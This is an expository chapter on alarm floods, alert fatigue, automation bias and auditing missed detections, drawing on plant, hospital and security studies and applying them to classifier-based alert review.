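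The standards use "alarm" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* quotes the ISA-18.2 definition, in which an alarm notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response". Under this definition, an alarm that gives the operator nothing to do is a design fault, even if it is accurate.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the usual test, in which a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Because the two thresholds differ, a rate that hovers around ten doesn't count as a series of separate floods. The guidance also collects benchmarks that apply to each operator's console.

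| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Share of alarms at high, medium and low priority | about 5%, 15% and 80% | far from the target |

Even if the two Milford Haven operators divided the alarms equally, each had more than ten times the flood test's limit.

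The limit on time in flood, one per cent of a month, allows about seven hours. Serious upsets are rare, so a plant could meet the limit and still have a flood in every emergency. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful.

### The evidence behind the benchmarks

The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, take action and see the plant respond. If every alarm took that long, an operator receiving alarms at the target rate would be busy all the time, and randomly timed alarms would pile up without limit. The target makes sense only if many alarms take less than ten minutes, or if the operator can handle another alarm while waiting for the plant to respond.

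Industry experience came before experiments. According to Atkinson, EEMUA 191 is based substantially on a 1997 research report for HSE. He notes that the report included a questionnaire on how useful operators found each alarm, and called the weights used to score it "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 added a suggested target score but left out that warning, and the later editions kept the target as a recommendation.

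Many control rooms exceed the target of one alarm per ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. The median was 1.77, so more than half the consoles exceeded the target. An HSE study found an average of five. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* (2010) also found a discrepancy between the standards and operators' actual workloads. Surveys like these can't establish what rate is safe.

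An industry consortium of operating companies and automation vendors therefore commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 participants ran a simulated pipeline. Response times were about the same at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but much longer at 20. A paper with the same title recommended a limit of one alarm a minute, matching the standards' threshold for an alarm flood.

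Those participants were students, and each test lasted ten minutes. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) then tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms. According to Chemical Processing, they averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, where a queue began to form.

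Overload made itself worse in this queue because operators had to spend more time assessing each new alarm. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, one arrives every 20 seconds. Operators who still took 19 seconds per alarm would just have kept up. At 26 seconds, they could handle about 23 in ten minutes, which would leave a backlog of about 40 after an hour.

At 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, two operators could have handled 50 to 70 of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven. Real alarms would probably take longer, since the people in the experiment had nothing else to do. Chemical Processing concludes that the benchmarks are conservative and that operators should be able to cope at sites that meet them. That is reasonable for the alarms alone, but Chemical Processing also says that alarm rates mean little without information about the rest of the workload.

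The experiments also suggest that low alarm rates are a poor test of staff. Professionals and students performed about equally at 10 alarms per ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20.

### Reviewing alarms one by one

The standards' method for reducing the load is rationalisation, in which a team that includes operators and engineers goes through the list of alarms and asks what each is for. A full review takes a lot of work, so existing plants often start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often for no good reason.

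The team first decides whether the alarm should exist. If no one has to act on it, the message can go into a log. HPOG's *Alarm handling* also suggests asking whether software should carry out the action instead of telling an operator to do it. The answers depend on judgement, and experienced people disagree. In Atkinson's study, 13 qualified operators rated the same 28 alarms in a simulator. For one alarm, five said it needed action, three said it needed a check, four only noted it and one called it a nuisance. Across all 28, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect reliability. A team therefore shouldn't remove an alarm just because one operator finds it useless.

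Each remaining alarm then needs a defined response and enough time to carry it out, as HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends. If a tank fills by 1% of its volume every minute and an operator needs 15 minutes to find and close the right valve, the alarm has to sound by the time the tank is 85% full. Safety studies often assume, without any real justification according to Atkinson, that operators fail to respond to only one alarm in ten. That assumption is especially doubtful if the tank is likely to overflow while many other alarms are sounding.

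An alarm's priority usually depends on how serious the consequences are and how little time remains to prevent them. Priority matters most when operators can't respond to every alarm. In the Louisiana experiments, operators maintained their response times for high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. This works only if few alarms have high priority. The IChemE Safety Centre treats too many high-priority alarms as a sign that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly.

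Duplicate alarms need a different remedy. If a pump stops, the operator may get separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and a rising tank level, all with the same priority as the pump failure that caused them. Software can hide these extra alarms and show the pump failure. A measurement that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers can stop this with a deadband, so that an alarm that sounds at 85% resets only when the level drops below, say, 83%. They can also require the level to stay above the limit for a few seconds before the alarm sounds, but this delays true alarms by the same amount. Computer security has the same problem. In a survey of executives that Erbacher cites, 64% of alerts were redundant.

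Operators can "shelve" an alarm that is temporarily useless, perhaps because a sensor is broken. Shelving hides the alarm for a limited time, and then the software brings it back. The time limit is a valuable safeguard. Exclusions in computer-security rules, by contrast, tend to stay in force for years.

Finally, the site keeps checking the results, because new equipment brings new alarms and old settings stop being suitable. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends tracking alarm rates, shelved alarms and alarms that have been active for a day or more, and requiring approval for every change. Before making a change, a team can use the past month's alarms to work out how many would have sounded under the new settings.

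### Results from plants

The published results from plants are mostly about the number of alarms. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes how a Solvay chemical plant in Pasadena compared its alarms with the recommended figures before changing anything, and credits the step-by-step method with the results the company needed.

A lower alarm count does not prove that people respond better, because a site can also lower the count by deleting alarms that someone needed. A stronger test would give operators the same simulated emergency before and after the change. Buddaraju cites a similar 2005 study of control-room displays, in which better displays cut the time operators took to deal with events such as leaks and power failures by 41%. This result supports giving operators clearer information, but it does not show that reducing the number of alarms helps.

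Leaving the alarm load as it is can also damage trust. HPOG describes an Australian gas plant, the site of explosions in 1998, where staff routinely ignored alarms. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 in one incident. The daily figure is only two to three alarms per ten minutes, close to the average in the 37-console study, so staff can get into the habit of ignoring alarms even at a rate that many control rooms accept.

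### Applying the method to classifiers

A plant may have thousands of alarms, but each refers to a known measurement and a known limit, so a team can review it before it sounds. With a learned classifier, nobody can list all the causes of false alerts in advance. Nobody at Omnilert, for example, could have known to include a bag of Doritos and plan how staff should respond. A team can review the causes of a classifier's false alerts only after the alerts occur, and an update or a change in the data may introduce new causes.

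The required response is also harder to define, because it depends on what the reviewer finds. An organisation can still decide who reviews each alert, how quickly, and what that person does if the alert is confirmed, dismissed or still unclear. Plants send an alarm to a particular operator's console, whereas Baltimore County's system sent the Kenwood alert to fifteen people. This interrupted all fifteen and increased the number of people who could act on the alert by mistake.

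Priority is the hardest part to transfer. Nobody can calculate how long a school has before a possible attack, as engineers can calculate how long a tank takes to overflow. A high classifier score doesn't mean that harm is close, so if staff review alerts in order of score, they may see a clear picture of a gun in a locked display case before a blurred one of a gun in a corridor. Setting priorities takes separate information about harm and urgency.

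Grouping duplicate alerts transfers well, since fifty frames of the same umbrella, or ten flagged messages from one conversation, can become one case. The search for bad actors also works if the team counts alerts by camera, account or phrase instead of by type of alarm. If one camera pointing at a mural produces a third of the false alerts, moving it may help more than retraining the classifier. Shelving is riskier because an engineer knows which hazard a shelved alarm warns of and can have someone watch for it, but a team that ignores a camera for a day could miss anything that happens in front of it.

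The alert rate per person, the worst ten minutes and the share of time in flood are easy measures to borrow. In the running example with four reviewers on duty, each gets about 1.75 alerts per ten minutes, which is above the standards' target but not yet poor. However, the IChemE Safety Centre says that the benchmark numbers suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries should adjust them. A reviewer who only assesses images could probably handle more alerts, while a dispatcher who is also taking emergency calls might manage far fewer.

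### Deliberate flooding

An attacker might overwhelm operators deliberately, which nobody intended at Milford Haven. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) describe what they call an informational denial-of-service attack, in which someone sets off many decoy alerts so that staff have no time for the alert about the real attack. This works even if the detector catches the real attack.

If an attacker adds 1,000 decoys a day to the running example and the ten reviewers pick alerts at random, they still review 960 alerts a day, but now out of 2,009. The detector still raises an alert for 90% of real events, so a test of the detector alone would show no change. But the share of real events that anyone reviews falls from 86% to 43%.

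Huang and Zhu propose software that makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that the operator can finish checking the others. It uses the results of the operator's earlier checks to learn which categories to play down. In simulations, it reduced the risk from these attacks by up to 20% compared with showing every alert normally. The operators were also simulated, with behaviour based on psychological findings about stress and attention, so the 20% may not hold for real staff. An attacker could also hide among the less noticeable alerts, so the team would need to check a random sample of them.

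The resources needed to create decoys limit what an attacker can do. In Huang and Zhu's model, the most destructive floods take more resources than they are worth to the attacker. This limit offers less protection to systems that screen text, where an attacker may be able to create a decoy just by typing a message. Grouping alerts by source helps if the decoys come from a few accounts, but not if the attacker can create thousands of them. In either case, a sudden surge warrants a separate investigation by someone who isn't also trying to clear the queue.

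## How repeated false alerts change people's responses

A reviewer who has checked hundreds of false alerts may close the next one after a glance, even if the team has enough staff and no other alerts are waiting. People tend to call any such change in response "alert fatigue", but it can have at least four causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The simplest reason people respond less after repeated false alerts is habituation, in which a response weakens as a signal repeats without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. People may also deliberately trust alerts less because they have learned that most are false. Workload can keep them from answering alerts they still believe. Even people who check every alert are more likely to overlook a real event when real events are rare.

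| Cause | When responses should get worse | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | As the same signal repeats, even if it is accurate | A new or changed signal |
| Lowered trust | As precision falls | Better precision, or a way to check |
| Workload | When other tasks compete for attention | Fewer tasks or more staff |
| Rarity of real events | As true cases become rarer among those checked | More true cases in the queue |

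Any of the four causes could explain a slow response. To tell them apart, researchers need an experiment that changes one cause at a time or a field study that measures several at once.

### Matching responses to precision

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering about half when half were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-nothing approach.

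Probability matching, which here means answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is right 75% of the time, while answering a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time. Answering every alarm is best if missing a real event is bad enough. Answering a random quarter is never better than both ignoring every alarm and answering every alarm. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, note that people tend to match probabilities even when it lowers their total reward.

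A later set of experiments found more varied behaviour. In the first, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. The students knew the percentage for their group because they had practised with feedback and then seen the exact figure, but they could not check individual alarms.

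By the second round, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all of them. These averages look like probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, but individual students responded differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one.

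Habituation can't easily explain these results. The researchers varied precision by changing how often faults occurred, so the groups with the least precise alarms must have heard the fewest. If repetition had been the main cause, those groups should have answered a larger share of their alarms, not a smaller one.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Manzey and colleagues call it rational to ignore low-precision alarms under these conditions. The students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so when only 10% of alarms were true, ignoring every alarm was right nine times out of ten. Ignoring alarms also left more time for other work, and the groups with the least precise alarms completed more supply orders.

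In most real jobs, a missed event is worse than a false alert, but checking alerts takes time. In the running example, 1 alert in 112 is true and each takes five minutes to review, so a reviewer finds a real event about once every nine hours. Ignoring the alerts makes sense only if finding that event is worth less than nine hours of other work. That might be true for a minor breach of a website's rules, but almost certainly not for a planned shooting. Even when skipping the check harms the organisation, a reviewer whose manager counts only closed cases may have good personal reasons to do it.

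A high override rate does not prove fatigue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are true. A reviewer who investigates carefully and accepts exactly those 100 has an override rate of 90%. A reviewer who accepts 100 alerts at random has the same override rate but catches only about ten of the real events.

It is harder to say how far trust falls in real use. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly answered quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true but slowed down markedly at 25%. The lowest precision in any of these experiments was 10%, more than ten times that of the running example, and the participants were mostly students who could lose only points.

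### When people can check an alert

Manzey and colleagues then let 80 other students check each alarm against an image of the heat inside the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on their other task.

Almost everyone stopped ignoring alarms. Of the 32 students in the groups with 10% and 30% precision, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second round. The rest kept checking, although most checks revealed a false alarm and the scoring penalised a missed fault no more than a needless correction.

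Checking alarms left the students less time for their other work. Students in the three groups with precision of 50% or less completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. When the researchers made the check take about 14 seconds, another 60 students checked only slightly less often, and just three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Adding a third task had a clearer effect, making students obey more alarms without checking them. At 70% precision, this became their most common response. Manzey and colleagues report that the extra work also affected how much being able to check alarms kept students from ignoring them. An earlier experiment they cite found that a heavier workload made people ignore more alarms, so being able to check may help less when staff are busy.

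Air traffic controllers can also check alerts quickly, because they are already watching the aircraft. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody answered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

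This is good evidence that false alerts don't always make people careless. But the conditions were favourable, because the staff were trained, they could see the situation for themselves, and more than half the alerts were true. A dispatcher who gets a message about an anonymous chat account may be trained but has neither of the other advantages.

### Compliance and reliance

False alerts may also affect what people do when the system is silent. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means trusting that silence indicates safety. In papers from 2001 and 2004, however, Joachim Meyer argued that the two are largely independent, with false alarms reducing compliance and missed events reducing reliance.

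In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than an aid that missed faults, which seemed to reduce only reliance.

Manzey and colleagues found no such crossover. In their experiment where students could not check for themselves, every student in the groups with 10%, 30% and 50% precision relied on the system's silence, despite large differences in false alarms. But silence was correct at least 86% of the time in all three groups, so the students had little reason to intervene. Other students, who could check, examined significantly more of the silent cases when silence was correct 93% of the time than when it was correct 98% of the time.

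Outside the laboratory, people rarely get the chance to learn this. The detector in the running example misses one real event a day among roughly 999,000 silent cases, so silence is correct 99.9999% of the time. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, silence would still be correct 99.9995% of the time. Staff can see that most alerts are false, but they can learn almost nothing from silence about how many real events the system misses.

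### Nurses and bedside monitors

The best field evidence comes from hospitals, partly because monitors record the time of every alarm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. About 85% were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 of these audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

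Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The hospital had added to the noise by setting several alarms to beep that the manufacturer's default settings displayed only as text. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure responses, so their study does not show how the noise affects nurses.

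For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff present. Among alarms for clinical conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward were non-actionable. The table groups response times by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

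| Recent non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

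In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more such alarms. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest ones took much longer. The ward nurses may have been choosing which alarms to answer at once and leaving the rest. However, the last row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. Cause and effect may also run the other way. If a nurse is busy with another patient for an hour, alarms accumulate in the first patient's room, and the next alarm there also gets a late response. The count of recent alarms would then reflect the nurse's workload as much as alarm fatigue.

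A larger study by the same research group adjusted for such factors. It used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children on one ward of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and it did not vary with the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

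Other factors did affect how quickly nurses responded to alarms. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two in 10.6. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 for other alarms. If one of the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention, they responded in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the average response to an actionable alarm took less than a minute, which suggests that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter.

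This looks more like workload and informed judgement than habituation, but a two-hour window is too short to detect a change that takes years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8. The difference might reflect long exposure to useless alarms, skill at recognising them, or the caution of beginners. The study also can't show how nurses would respond if most alarms were true, because nobody on that ward had worked under those conditions.

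Summaries of the research often miss this distinction. The US government digest PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) says that the low share of actionable alarms shows why it is important to address alarm fatigue, but does not mention that recent exposure to nonactionable alarms had no effect on response time.

### Repeated reminders and the amount of work

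Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, covering more than 1.2 million computer reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

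Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

The effect of repetition is partly arithmetic. Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for clinicians at the lower quartile and 35.1% for those at the upper quartile. Ancker and colleagues estimate that this difference is associated with about a 32% lower acceptance rate. If all clinicians accepted new reminders at the same rate and never accepted repeats, acceptance would still be 22% lower at the upper quartile because fewer of the reminders were new. Clinicians did accept some repeats, about 12% of those whose first instance they had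 overridden and 48% of those whose first instance they had accepted, so the arithmetic explains less than a 22% drop. The rest of the difference could come from fatigue, or from differences among the clinicians and among their patients.

The finding about workload also calls for caution, because a yearly count of appointments is a poor measure of whether a doctor was running late when a reminder appeared. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what overload should cause. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this result.

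The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders over time to look for habituation. If repetition wore down responses, acceptance should have been highest at the start and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the decline. However, six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general.

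In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. This may be habituation, but the doctors may also have learned which patients would not qualify. A cleaner test would change the look or sound of an alert without changing its precision. If responses recovered, habituation would be the likely cause of the decline.

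Some staff avoid fatigue by ignoring alerts altogether. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the ineffective alerts in the hospital's records system, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

### Overlooking rare targets

The fourth cause is the low-prevalence effect, in which people who do look miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

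A follow-up by the same group found that people became more willing to decide that nothing was there, although they could still tell tools from other objects as well as before. But some of the misses may come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people who had got used to answering "no" often pressed the wrong key and knew it at once. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An undo button is therefore a simple precaution for alert reviewers.

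The low-prevalence effect gives another reason to filter alerts before people see them. In the running example, only 0.9% of the alerts that reviewers see are true, which is close to the rarest condition in the experiment. The detector alone catches 90% of real events, but if reviewers miss 30% of the true alerts, the whole system catches 63%. The second check described earlier raised precision to about 30% and lowered sensitivity to 85.5%. If reviewers then missed only 10% of the true alerts, the system would catch 77%. Filtering would lose a few real events but keep reviewers from missing a larger number. The miss rates come from a laboratory or are assumed, so a team would have to measure its own.

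### Accepting alerts too readily

The opposite error, accepting an alert without a proper check, becomes more likely as a system improves. In the experiment where students could check alarms, they responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to only 87% when 90% were true. With the more reliable system, they often acted on alarms without checking them, including false alarms that an eight-second check would have revealed.

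If reviewers approved every alert from a detector with 90% precision, 100 of every 1,000 cases they passed to the police would be false. Each false case would also carry the authority of a human review, even though no one had really checked it.

Experienced specialists can also be misled by wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

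The security analysts in Microsoft's 2025 trial also missed far more malicious emails when the software had wrongly labelled them harmless than when they worked without it. Overload may make this worse. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the ways analysts cope with a constant stream of poor alerts include relying too heavily on a tool's severity score, skimming by severity, and suppressing whole categories of alerts. An attacker who knows what kinds of activity get low scores can exploit all three habits.

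AI coding tools have made many more people reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of these requests.

That approval rate may reflect careless approval, but it isn't proof of it, just as an override rate isn't proof of fatigue. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. The 7% refusal rate doesn't show that people are paying attention either, since a user may refuse a harmless command because their plans changed. Judging whether the prompts protect anyone would require knowing what share of dangerous requests users refuse, and whether that share falls as the number of prompts grows.

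### Remedies with measured effects

Giving people a quick way to check alarms had the largest effect in these experiments. Students with only one other task then ignored almost no alarms, but they got less of that task done. A camera alert might offer a similar check by showing the flagged frame next to the original video from the seconds before and after it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of person and machine. The heat image, by contrast, worked because the students could use it to reach their own conclusion and because it was always accurate.

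Removing useless alerts is sensible, but it is easy to overstate how much this changes behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall this much without any pharmacist changing a decision. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, the override rate is 93%. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that everyone overrides, pharmacists still accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate falls to 86%. A better measure would be whether they accept more of the alerts that matter.

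Graded alerts interrupt more strongly for serious warnings than for minor ones. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug information. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with graded alerts and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% and 34% of the most severe alerts, but the graded system did not allow doctors to override those. The comparison for moderately severe alerts is more informative because doctors could override them, and they accepted 29% and 10%. This is a large difference, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

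*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes tiered alerts as feasible in single-site studies. They depend on accurate grading, because staff will treat a real threat as minor if a classifier gives it a low grade.

Training has shown a smaller gain. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared intensive-care nurses' responses before and after they received a manual. The share of alarms they handled effectively, by finding the cause and either acting on it or telling a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half of the alarms still got a late response, a tap on the silence button or no response.

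Because real events are rare, some systems insert test cases. Airport X-ray machines, for example, can add an image of a weapon to a harmless bag. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) reduced misses by interrupting the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. People continued to perform better when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to reduce misses failed.

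Raising the share of true-looking cases in the running example from 0.9% to 10% would require about 102 test cases a day, which would add eight and a half hours of review. A team could use fewer and concentrate them in short practice sessions, as in the experiment. Test cases also let the team directly measure how many true alerts reviewers miss, which override rates cannot show. They must stay within the review team, because a test alert that reached an officer on patrol could cause the harm that review is meant to prevent.

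The evidence for job rotation is less direct. The Philadelphia nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, which is a reason to try shorter turns at the screen but does not show how much they would help. A break may help if the nurses slow down because they are tired. Rotation is less likely to help if they slow down because they know that 99.6% of the alarms require no action, since the nurses who replace them will know this too.

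## Learning from alerts whose outcomes are rarely checked

A nurse who answers a bedside alarm can usually see whether the patient needs help, but most people who handle alerts learn much less. Usually nobody investigates the cases that triggered no alert, reviewers close many alerts without finding out what happened, and some outcomes take months to emerge. An organisation can therefore run a detector for years without knowing how many real events it misses.

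Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded answer for a case, such as "real event" or "harmless", and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem. By 1983, medical researchers had already described a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only patients selected for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same difficulty in child-protection hotlines, where the outcome of a report is known only if someone decides to look into it.

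### What a team can learn from its alerts

In the running example, the detector raises 1,009 alerts a day. Suppose the team investigates every one and correctly finds that 9 are true. The table shows three situations that would look identical to this team.

| | Few misses | More misses | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
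| Missed events a day | 1 | 9 | 91 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 9% |

The team can calculate precision exactly. It can also estimate the false-positive rate, because nearly all of the million cases are harmless no matter how many events the detector misses. But the alerts contain no information about sensitivity.

Even precision becomes uncertain when reviewers close alerts without deciding whether they were correct. Suppose reviewers confirm 5 alerts, rule out 700 and close the other 304 because they can't tell. Precision could be anywhere from 0.5% to 31%. If the database records those 304 alerts as false, the calculated precision will be 0.5%.

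Late outcomes cause a different error by making recent precision look too low. If only 3 of each day's 9 true alerts are confirmed within a month, last month's precision will look like 0.3%, and a manager comparing it with last year's 0.9% may think the detector has got worse. Comparing alerts of the same age avoids this. The right response to an alert can also change in the meantime. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sign of attack that analysts once had to escalate but can dismiss now that the network blocks it.

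### Auditing cases that triggered no alert

To estimate sensitivity, a team has to look for real events among the cases it would normally ignore. The running example has 998,991 of these a day, one of which is a real event. A team that checks 1,000 at random will almost certainly find no real events. By the rule of three, that result only makes it unlikely that more than 0.3% of the ignored cases are real events, so as far as the team can tell, the detector could still be missing about 3,000 events a day.

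To show that the detector probably catches at least half of real events, the team has to rule out more than nine misses a day. That requires about 333,000 checks that find no missed events. At 12 checks an hour, the work would take nearly 28,000 hours, as long as reviewing 330 days of alerts. Staff have to check every case, not just the alerts as in a test of the false-positive rate.

The checks have a base-rate problem too. If checkers wrongly call 1 harmless case in 10,000 a real event, 333,000 checks will produce about 33 mistaken finds and probably no real one. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, make the same point about audits at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling software wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the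 violations it finds are mistakes. Someone therefore has to recheck every find.

Checkers can also overlook real events. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 online comments that professional raters had labelled. They thought 8% of the comments labelled harmless might break a rule, but doubted at most 2% of the labels in each category of violation. The researchers were not trained raters, so some of these doubts may be wrong.

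Some alerts can't be audited this way. A reviewer can look at an unflagged photograph, but police can't search random passers-by to find out how many guns a camera missed. In such cases, operators learn about missed events only when they come to light in other ways. The supercomputing centre's alerts caught 7 of its 11 known attacks, but the true share is lower if other attacks remain undiscovered.

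### Sampling near the threshold

A team can find more misses for the same effort by checking high-scoring unflagged cases more often, because many missed events score just below the threshold. Suppose each day's 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 80% of the misses. Checking 1,000 of these a day would find a miss about every 12 days, while checking 1,000 at random from all unflagged cases would find one about every 1,000 days. Because the team checks a tenth of the high-scoring group, each miss it finds there represents ten misses in that group.

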